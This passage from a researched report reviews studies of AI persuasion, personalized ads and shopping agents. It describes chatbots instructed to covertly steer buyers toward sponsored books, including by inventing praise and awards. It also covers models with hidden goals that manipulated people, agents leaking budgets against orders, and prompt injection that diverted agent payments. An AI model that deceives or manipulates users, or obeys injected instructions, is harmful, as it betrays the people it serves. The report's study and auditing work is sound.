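GPT-4 without personal information also did better than those human opponents, by an estimated 21.9%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so tailoring raised the odds by roughly 49%. The article originally described the effect of tailoring as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and corrected the p-value to 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). The 95% confidence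 interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

Human opponents who received the same facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't, and the estimated effect of having them was slightly negative. Perhaps people can't work out in a few minutes how a stranger's age and job should change an argument about school uniforms.

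The debate format also makes the result hard to apply to sales, because a customer asking about filters has no side to defend. The researchers assigned each participant a side at random, so some people had to defend views they didn't hold. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move towards the side they were told to argue. Part of GPT-4's apparent success may therefore have come from weakening this tendency.

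### Single messages and donations

Studies of single messages, rather than conversations, have also had mixed results. In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported four studies with 1,788 participants on subjects including exercise, the environment and charitable giving. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), messages personalized by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalized messages.

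In Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment, however, texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. The 835 American participants read about ten divisive questions, mostly chosen because participants in the GPT-4 debates had often changed their minds about them. The experiment didn't include untailored GPT-4 texts, so we can't tell whether tailoring helped, hurt or did nothing.

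Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) directly compared generic and tailored charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. In two experiments, about 650 Americans each divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a short appeal for each charity. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite sort of person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal written for a young, secular, liberal woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest.

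In the first experiment, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals raised less. In the second, readers gave 13.7% of their bonus to charities with tailored appeals, 11.1% to those with generic appeals and 11.0% to those with wrongly tailored ones. The gain from tailoring was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per appeal.

The AI-written appeals were the same in both experiments. In the second, the human writers were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The donation figures combine human and AI appeals, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that GPT-4.5 tailors well. In the second experiment, readers rated the tailored and generic AI appeals almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated the wrongly tailored ones 4.55. Wrong tailoring did not similarly lower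 the ratings of human-written appeals, perhaps because people tailor less heavily than GPT-4.5 does.

Wrong guesses about customers' beliefs could therefore matter a great deal to a store. But Caffier and colleagues reversed every characteristic at once, and a real system would more often get only one wrong. Donations in the second experiment also suggest that even a message based on a completely wrong profile may do little worse than a generic one.

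### Why the results differ

The experiments gave the models different kinds of information about participants. Age and gender are weak guides to what someone believes about a particular issue, so tailoring to demographics might fail even if tailoring to beliefs would work. But Hackenburg and colleagues still found only a small benefit when they told the models what participants thought about the issue and why, so a lack of information about beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

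The benefit may be small partly because a model that starts with no information about a participant can still learn about her from her replies. If the worried shopper tells a chatbot that she doesn't trust the water authority, it can switch to an independent laboratory's figures without having a profile of her. The 0.43 points measure only the added value of knowing her views in advance. Advance information should matter more for a single message, because the writer has no chance to learn about the reader along the way.

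Conversations can also address the particular reasons someone gives for a factual belief. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which personalized conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, an effect that lasted two months. A chatbot might do the same for a shopper who wrongly thinks the authority is hiding contamination. But the 20% is the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much personalization contributed.

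Tailoring also looks better when it is compared with a weak generic message. A vague appeal to "support our cause" is easier to improve than a message that already contains the strongest evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which new information moved people's opinions in the same direction largely regardless of their starting beliefs or demographics. If most people respond to the same facts in similar ways, choosing different facts for each person can't add much. In the filter example, by contrast, the two groups needed different messages because the same recommendation persuaded only one of them.

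Sample size probably explains some of the disagreement as well. The GPT-4 debates had only 150 to 300 participants in each of the four main conditions, too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance. Combining studies does not easily settle the question either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Only one estimate involved personalization, and it came from the GPT-4 debates.

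Knowing customers' beliefs may help a seller decide whom to approach, even if it helps little in choosing what to say. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations moved participants by an average of 9.4 points, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. People who already agree have less room to move, which probably explains much of the difference. A store could use its estimates to reserve long conversations about contamination for customers who doubt they need a filter, and offer a quick checkout to those who are already convinced.

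### Inferred beliefs

The experiments on politics, debates and donations all used information that participants knowingly gave in a survey. A store that reads a customer's messages would have to infer much of this information, and some of its guesses would be wrong. Suppose a correct guess adds the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured and a wrong guess subtracts the same amount. If 80% of guesses are correct, the average gain falls to about 0.26 points. If a wrong guess instead does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the average gain at that accuracy is zero.

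One small experiment used information that participants hadn't chosen to share. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew about this, participants rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive than the others on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

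These are large effects, but the measurements may not have caused them. The chatbot that received the measurements was also told to work out the person's state and adjust its tone, while the other version was not. That chatbot also asked fewer questions, so participants may have found it more convincing because it was more assertive. Heart rate is a sign of excitement or stress, not of what someone believes.

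The sensing's advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points after participants learned about it. Wei and colleagues can't tell whether the disclosure caused this drop, because the conversations after disclosure always came last. If disclosure did cause the drop, sellers would have a reason to hide what they infer about their customers.

A direct test of inferred beliefs would compare three versions of each message: a strong generic one, one tailored to what a person says she believes, and one tailored to what a model has guessed from her ordinary chats. The difference between the generic version and the one based on her stated beliefs would show how much knowing her beliefs adds to persuasion. The difference between the two tailored versions would show how much of that gain is lost to the model's mistakes.

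## Experiments on chatbots that sell

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, but a change of opinion doesn't always lead to a purchase. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied product choices instead. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from an online catalog, and tested whether a chatbot could steer them towards particular titles.

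### The bookshop experiment

The catalog held 5,495 popular books with Kindle prices from $2.99 to $10, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

About 400 participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The others told a chatbot what they wanted to read. The chatbot ran on one of five models, three of them American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). For each request, it received the five closest matches in the catalog, one of which was sponsored.

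The chatbot came in four versions. The first put sponsored books at the front but used the catalog's neutral descriptions. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

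| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favored. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

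Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance.

Without labels or concealment, most people whom the chatbot tried to persuade didn't suspect that it was promoting anything. Only 22.3% reported any bias, and they were right about 80% of the books they named.

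These effects are hard to compare with the few points by which chatbots shift political opinions, though they look much larger. Someone choosing among five books that all fit her request probably has no strong preference between them, and she has asked for a recommendation.

### How the models promoted books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' sales techniques into 11 strategies. Three newer language models then labeled every book description, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. The table compares how often the chatbot used the main strategies for sponsored and other books when it had instructions to persuade but no instructions to hide it.

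| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Difference in use, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Used superlatives or emotional language | 96 more for sponsored books |
| Personalization | Linked the book to the user's stated tastes or reading history | 65 more for sponsored books |
| Embellishment | Added plausible praise that the catalog couldn't confirm | 43 more for sponsored books |
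| Social proof | Gave popularity as a reason to read the book | 33 more for sponsored books |
| Hard fabrication | Made a false claim, such as inventing an award | 3 more for sponsored books |
| Active hedging | Added caveats or warnings | 55 more for other books |
| Understated description | Gave a flat description with no reason to read the book | 42 more for other books |

The remaining strategies were presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality, comparing other books unfavorably, and making unconfirmed or false criticisms of them.

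The strategies most closely linked to success were the ones that made other books less appealing. After accounting for the other strategies, a conversation in which the chatbot hedged about every other book but never about the sponsored ones would be about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one with equal hedging about both. The figure was 19 points for understated descriptions and 12 for personalization. Nearly every sponsored book got lavish praise, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the praise helped.

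These figures don't prove that hedging caused people to change their choices, because the models picked their strategies in response to each user. An undecided user might both prompt more hedging and be easier to persuade. But the pattern suggests that a store could sell a $400 under-sink water filter without exaggerating its benefits, by having its chatbot describe the filter at length and say only that the $40 jug is "fine for light use."

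Personalization is the strategy most relevant to inferred beliefs, but in this experiment it meant repeating a reader's tastes back to her, for example by saying that a novel was perfect for someone who loves slow mysteries. Salvi and colleagues didn't give the models estimates of anyone's political, moral or factual beliefs, or systematically match messages to them. They didn't vary prices either, so the experiment is about steering, not personalized pricing. They note that an advertiser who matched sponsored products to customers' preferences might get even larger effects.

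### Did people value what they chose?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the five versions of the shop, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced participants, since people who had merely gone along with a sales pitch should have been more likely to take the money.

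Another explanation is that most people didn't much want the book they had picked, whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, even though the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. The sponsored book was also chosen at random from five close matches, so steering someone towards it probably did them little harm. A store that promoted its most profitable products could do more. People enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, but they weren't more confident that their book suited them or more likely to expect to read it.

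The researchers then told participants about the sponsorship and let them decide again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. Since only about a third had kept their book in the first place, a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. (The researchers later found that they couldn't supply the eBooks and paid the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

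Participants did not spend their own money on the books, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A customer about to spend $200 on a water filter would probably read a few reviews first.

### Personality-matched ads

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people judged advertisements that a language model or a human expert had written for one of two personality traits. These were openness, which includes curiosity and a liking for new things, and neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions. People with the matching trait liked the two kinds of ad about equally, preferring the model's 51.1% of the time.

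In a second experiment, with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues tested ads that used general principles such as appeals to authority and to what other people do. This time, people preferred the AI-generated ads 59.1% of the time. That share fell by 21.2 percentage points when people correctly recognized the ads as AI-made, but the AI ads still beat the human ads overall.

These experiments compared ads written by AI with ads written by humans, so they don't show whether general appeals work better than personalized ones. The second experiment also added pictures, which may explain part of the improvement. Participants chose the better of two ads, which doesn't show that they would buy the product, and the personalized ads targeted personality traits rather than beliefs. Still, if a model can match a professional copywriter at almost no cost, a store can afford to write a different ad for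 every customer even if tailoring improves sales only slightly.

### Ads inside answers and hidden incentives

A chatbot can also insert an advertisement into an ordinary answer. Meguellati and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, who found that people often failed to notice personalized ads in a chatbot's responses unless the ads were labeled. When the ads were labeled, people trusted the chatbot less and found the ads more intrusive.

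This gives a company a reason to hide its ads, although getting caught could damage users' trust more than labeling the ads would. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Several worried that hidden ads would influence them without their knowledge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out a similar tradeoff in ad placement, since an ad at the start of an answer is easy to notice but delays the information the user wanted.

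A hidden commercial incentive can also shape advice that contains no advertisement. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to encourage unnecessary spending or serve its owner's interests in some other way. In others, it had secret instructions to help the user, for instance by pointing out cheaper options, or it had no hidden aim. Some versions also received the user's answers to a questionnaire about their values and personality.

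Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices. The average rating rose by 3.3 points, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of people changed their ratings a lot while many barely changed theirs. The average covers every version of the model, including the helpful ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of a harmful incentive.

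Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on all the conversations. Most of the scores had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. An inspector who searched a store's chat logs for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that changed customers' minds the most.

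Language models did better when asked to predict each person's new rating directly, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between predicted and actual changes. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help. This adds a little evidence that what a customer says in the conversation matters more than a profile prepared beforehand, although the four models tested are now old.

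Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues in which AI systems with hidden manipulative goals moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Systems given only a hidden goal were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. A seller might therefore make a chatbot manipulative just by giving it the wrong goal.

### What companies have deployed

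OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and a low-cost plan called Go.

ChatGPT's ads differ from the persuasive chatbots in the bookshop. According to OpenAI's user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, usually appear below its answers with a label, and don't influence those answers. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Tang and colleagues tested ads inside the answers, so OpenAI's report doesn't contradict their results.

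ChatGPT's choice of ad depends on the conversation. OpenAI's guide *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that advertisers can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant. An auction then takes both relevance and bids into account. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model uses several messages to infer what the user wants. If ad personalization is on, past chats and saved memories can also affect the choice. Users can turn personalization off, and OpenAI didn't initially offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

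A water filter company could therefore reach people who share the shopper's beliefs without anyone building a profile of them. If it asked to advertise in conversations about unsafe tap water, many of the people who saw its ad would already think their water was unsafe.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Choi (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that some American advertisers are taking part, and that OpenAI labels these conversations and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. OpenAI is also introducing a tool that adjusts an ad's wording to the conversation.

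A Sponsored Agent would not automatically know that the shopper distrusts her water authority, but she might well tell it, as she told the store's chatbot. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers covers ChatGPT but not the sponsored agent, which represents the seller. The bookshop results are more relevant to these agents than to ordinary ads, although the experiment's chatbots, unlike a Sponsored Agent, appeared to be neutral advisers.

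Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT's ads lead to purchases. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of a company announcement, reports that the measurement firm WorkMagic found a statistically significant increase in sales for the wellness brand Dose. This result doesn't show how much of the increase came from matching ads to conversations.

Other companies have deployed related products, including Google's AI-written search ads and Amazon's shopping assistant. Some also let customers complete a purchase through an assistant, and OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in 2025. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025. This includes any purchase in which AI helped, so the share who let an agent buy something for them may be much lower.

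### Company rules on sensitive beliefs

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, keep ads out of conversations that involve political persuasion or focus on contentious social issues. They also keep ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition in the user's family, serious financial hardship or emotional vulnerability. The policies ban political ads everywhere in ChatGPT. In April 2026, OpenAI stopped excluding medical, legal and financial advice by default.

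The water-filter shopper would probably still see ads. Her conversation is mainly about a kitchen appliance, and OpenAI says a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out ads. Her fear that the water might make her children ill is not a health condition. If she said her son was already seriously ill, OpenAI's rules should prevent ads from appearing.

These rules mostly cover where ads can appear and leave open what OpenAI's own system may infer. The company doesn't share users' chats with advertisers, but it uses "select signals" from past chats to choose ads. It doesn't specify whether those signals could include a person's apparent political leaning.

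The rules for businesses are more explicit. Advertisers can upload customer data to target ads, but OpenAI's *Ad tools terms* require them to have collected it themselves, not bought it from a data broker. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, reports that the terms also prohibit data about political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. According to OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, the company's usage policies restrict profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes. These policies apply to businesses that build chatbots on OpenAI's models. A store that recorded its customers' distrust of public authorities might violate this restriction, though outsiders would have trouble finding out.

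OpenAI can also receive information about what people buy. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* describes an April 2026 update that states this explicitly. A company with both chat histories and purchase records would have much of what it needed to estimate how beliefs affect willingness to pay. No public evidence shows that OpenAI does this, and advertisers set their own prices.

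Google, like Meta, restricts the use of political information. Google's *Political affiliation in personalized advertising* bars ads that involve political affiliation from using "lookalike" audiences, which are people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Advertisers can still choose audiences by location, interests and life events, all of which can suggest a person's politics.

### Why labels did little, and what might do more

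The share of sponsored choices in the bookshop fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported margins of error suggest that the warning and labels might have reduced the share by as much as 12 percentage points or increased it by about one, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the groups with and without labels came from separate studies a few weeks apart.

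Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot very persuasive. If participants had treated its praise of sponsored books as worthless, they should have chosen those books about 20% of the time, since sponsorship had nothing to do with quality. But they didn't know the two were unrelated, and they may have assumed that a book worth advertising was probably decent.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. A reader who sees "Sponsored" learns that someone wants to sell her a book, but not that the chatbot is choosing its words to make her want it. This could also explain the low detection score in that group, because a participant who saw every label but didn't think the chatbot was biased would have scored zero.

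The labels also mostly missed the tactics most strongly linked to success, hedging and flat descriptions, because the chatbot used them mainly on unlabeled books. A reader who distrusted the praise for a sponsored thriller might still believe a warning that the other four books were slow. With labels, the chatbot behaved much as it did without them, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

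A fuller explanation seems to have some effect. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, people who had seen the warning and labels still became 5 points less likely to keep their book, the same fall as among people who had seen no labels. They must have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels, or become more annoyed. But they got the explanation after they had chosen, and their only alternative to keeping the book was a dollar. A better test would give people the explanation beforehand, or let them choose another book afterwards.

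A more informative notice might read, "This assistant has instructions to recommend the first book and discourage you from choosing the others." A shop could also show neutral descriptions of every book, similar in length, beside the chatbot's comments. No experiment like this one has tested either idea, but the second would directly counter the chatbot's tendency to neglect the alternatives.

Salvi and colleagues favor changing the chatbot itself, such as by separating recommendations from commercial goals, limiting certain persuasive techniques, and having independent auditors inspect its instructions. The results from their neutral chatbot offer some support for the first idea. It put sponsored books first but had no instructions to sell them, and only 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book.

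Disclosure about inferred beliefs would need to go further. ChatGPT already lets users ask why they are seeing an ad. A store's chatbot could similarly tell the shopper, "We're showing you independent test results because you seem to distrust your water authority." She could correct a wrong guess or ask for the authority's figures too. But she might find the message unsettling and leave, which gives the store a reason not to send it.

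## Technical defenses and shopping agents that act for the buyer

A store has little reason to tell customers what it has inferred about them, so customers need defenses that don't depend on its goodwill. They can hide their beliefs from the store or send an agent to bargain for them. Outsiders can test whether a store's prices vary with customers' beliefs, and companies that make language models can train them to refuse instructions to manipulate customers.

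### Hiding the signal

The simplest precaution is to tell a shopping agent not to reveal private information, but agents don't always obey. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Many still did so when the seller asked early in the negotiation. Some sellers then raised their price towards the buyer's budget, even above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

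An agent can also obey an order not to disclose information about the customer and still reveal it through how it shops, because the order only forbids saying certain things. In the headphone experiment by Alavi and Nozari, the clues came from the agents' shopping behavior.

Alavi and Nozari therefore propose three designs that change what information the agent has or what the seller can see, but they haven't tested them. The table applies each design to the water-filter shopper.

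| Design | What it does | What the store sees | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymizing intermediary | Turns her description into a generic query before it reaches the agent that talks to the store | A request for a filter that removes lead | Advice that takes account of her children, kitchen or worries |
| Profile rotation | Presents a different persona in each session | A worried parent on one visit, a tea drinker on the next | Recommendations that suit her, and continuity between visits |
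| Federated aggregation | Mixes her requests with those of many other buyers | Requests that it can't link to a particular person | Personal discounts and help based on her past orders |

An intermediary could avoid much of the loss by asking the store for the price and specifications of every filter and comparing them privately. The store would then learn little except which filter the customer bought. If the intermediary asked only about lead, the store could guess that she was worried about lead.

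Rotation makes the store's guesses less reliable. In the earlier example, half of the customers would pay $100 and half $150, and the store gained from charging them different prices only if it labeled more than two-thirds of them correctly. Suppose it normally labels 80% correctly, but agents present a random persona in 45% of sessions, and its labels in those sessions are right only half the time. Its overall accuracy falls to 66.5%, and it earns more by charging everyone $100. Rotation works this way only if many customers take part. If a customer with a $100 limit rotated alone, the store would more often label her as willing to pay $150 and quote her a price she wouldn't pay.

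Aggregation keeps customers anonymous, which prevents a store from building a profile of each one over several visits. But the store could still estimate the most a customer would pay from a single conversation and quote that customer a high price. To prevent this, the group would have to negotiate one price for all its members, as a buying club does.

Stores that profit from personalized prices have no reason to offer these designs. The maker of a general assistant would have some reason to offer them if its users paid for a subscription. If it made its money from advertising or commissions, it might earn more by letting stores learn more about its users.

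### Bargaining for the buyer

A buyer agent can also haggle. Zhu and colleagues had nine models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's model did. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller.

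The researchers also compared negotiations involving a weaker agent with ones in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models earned 7% to 14% less. For a $200 filter, the buyer would pay an extra $2 to $4.

An agent's mistakes could cost the customer more. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the customer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in about 6%, while the other OpenAI models and the DeepSeek models stayed below 3%. When the budget was generous, agents tended to accept any offer below it, and average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. A customer might therefore do better by giving her agent a limit below her real one, though she might miss a deal she would have accepted. All of these models are now old, and current ones probably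 make fewer such mistakes.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a test with real people, found a larger gap. Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them during the negotiations. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less on average, about 12% of the $20 average price. Secondhand goods have no list price, which may leave more room for haggling than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

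People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. However, this was a pilot among colleagues, and a company selling to strangers might bargain much harder.

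A more capable model doesn't always get a better price. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents for a supplier and a business customer. In a test of OpenAI models, the stronger one got a larger share of the gains. But Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models. Capability more reliably protected users from bad deals. The weakest group of models agreed to deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

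Having more information may not help an agent either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes bargaining tests with five models in which the side with private information got less of the gains, whether it was the buyer or the seller. Standard theory predicts the opposite. Sellers may therefore need to train their agents specifically to exploit what they know.

### What agents choose when nobody tells them

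Most shops don't haggle, so an agent's choice of product will often matter more than its bargaining. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotel rooms in New York, with no information about the traveler's tastes. When choosing between the same pairs of rooms, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393.

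Five models picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever set the order of the list largely decided what they bought. Of the other 23 models, 11 favored all five big hotel chains over similar independent hotels, though that number fell to seven when Kireyev accounted for neighborhood.

More capable models chose more consistently, but their preferences followed no simple pattern. For a $250 room, GPT-5.4's choices implied that an extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107. The figure was $500 for the smallest model in the same family and at most about $61 in studies of human travelers. The models' figures depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The model's own preferences determined how much to spend here, though a more expensive hotel isn't necessarily a bad choice.

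A customer can correct this by telling the agent more about herself. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found in a similar hotel test that models were willing to pay less when the user was a student on a budget or had chosen cheap rooms before, and more when the user was a business traveler or had chosen expensive ones. But a fuller description also makes it easier for a seller to work out what the customer would pay.

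Sellers can mislead agents as well as people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses advertised fake awards or reviews, and some hid instructions to the agent in a product description (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and some smaller models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

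Shopping agents had trouble even in honest markets. The best models came close to the ideal result when given the three best matches for a request, but did worse when they had to search. Showing them 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so a store could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price.

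*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a way to measure such weaknesses in money. An auditor shows an agent two products that differ only in a marketing phrase, then raises the price of the one with the phrase until the agent stops choosing it. The maker of a shopping agent could run this test before release, and customers could use published results to choose an agent.

### Do customers with better agents pay less?

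Customers with better agents would probably pay somewhat less, judging from the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Anthropic. Neither test included customers who shopped for themselves, and the difference in price between having an agent and having none could be larger than the difference between a better agent and a worse one. A store that personalizes prices might also treat the lack of a good agent as a sign that a customer won't compare offers, and charge her more.

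*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second seems hard to apply to shopping, since a customer with a weak agent still needs to buy from large companies. The paper also points out that agents could reduce the existing inequality of power between online platforms and their users.

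Better agents might not help customers once sellers adapt to them. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two companies that sold subscriptions with complicated fees. One version of the AI buyer had a calculator, and another received the verified total cost of each offer. On a fixed set of offers, the buyer with the calculator chose the best one 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the buyer with verified totals. Ning then worked out which prices and fee descriptions the companies could profitably use against each buyer. In the worst case for customers, their surplus was 33 units with the calculator and 53 with verified totals.

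The buyer with the calculator made fewer mistakes, and they cost less on average, so neither their number nor their size explains why it did worse. Ning points out that a seller can profit from even a rare mistake if the buyer makes it when the markup is high, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause. The result is also uncertain, since the difference ranged from −13 to 34 units when Ning repeated the analysis on resampled data. The experiment still suggests that developers should test shopping agents against sellers who respond to them.

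Companies that make shopping assistants can attract users by saving them money, but many also want income from sellers. A store that makes its own assistant, as Amazon does, has an even clearer conflict of interest. Consumer organizations have a better reason to build an agent that works only for the buyer, though they have much less money.

### Testing whether prices respond to beliefs

An audit can check a store's prices without its cooperation. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the quantity to measure as:

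effect = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is the outcome, such as the price of a filter, and E is its average. The test customer's behavior, π, stays the same, while the signal the store sees changes from s₀ to s₁. For the water-filter shopper, s₀ could be a remark that she trusts the water authority, and s₁ a remark of similar length that she distrusts it.

Real customers who hold different beliefs also behave differently, so comparing their prices can't isolate the effect of a belief. Simple scripts keep behavior constant but are unrealistic. Morosini and colleagues instead had language models run 1,120 accounts on the social network X, 80 for each of 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location they showed the platform. On average, these signals made almost no difference to the posts the accounts saw. But for individual personas, significant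 effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in both directions. An audit that used only one type of customer could miss these effects.

The auditor also has to measure how much results vary without personalization. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), a study of Amazon, gave each control account an identical twin. Differences between twins had to be noise, so only larger differences between other accounts counted as personalization. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020) used identical browsers and similar computers. It also cites research on Google in which one search affected another made less than 11 minutes later.

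These methods would strengthen the simple test of a filter store described earlier, in which half of the requests include a remark about the water authority:

1. Use matched pairs of accounts, and choose at random which one expresses distrust and which expresses trust.
2. Have both accounts ask at the same moment, so that price changes over time affect them equally.
3. Record the first product recommended as well as the price and any discount.
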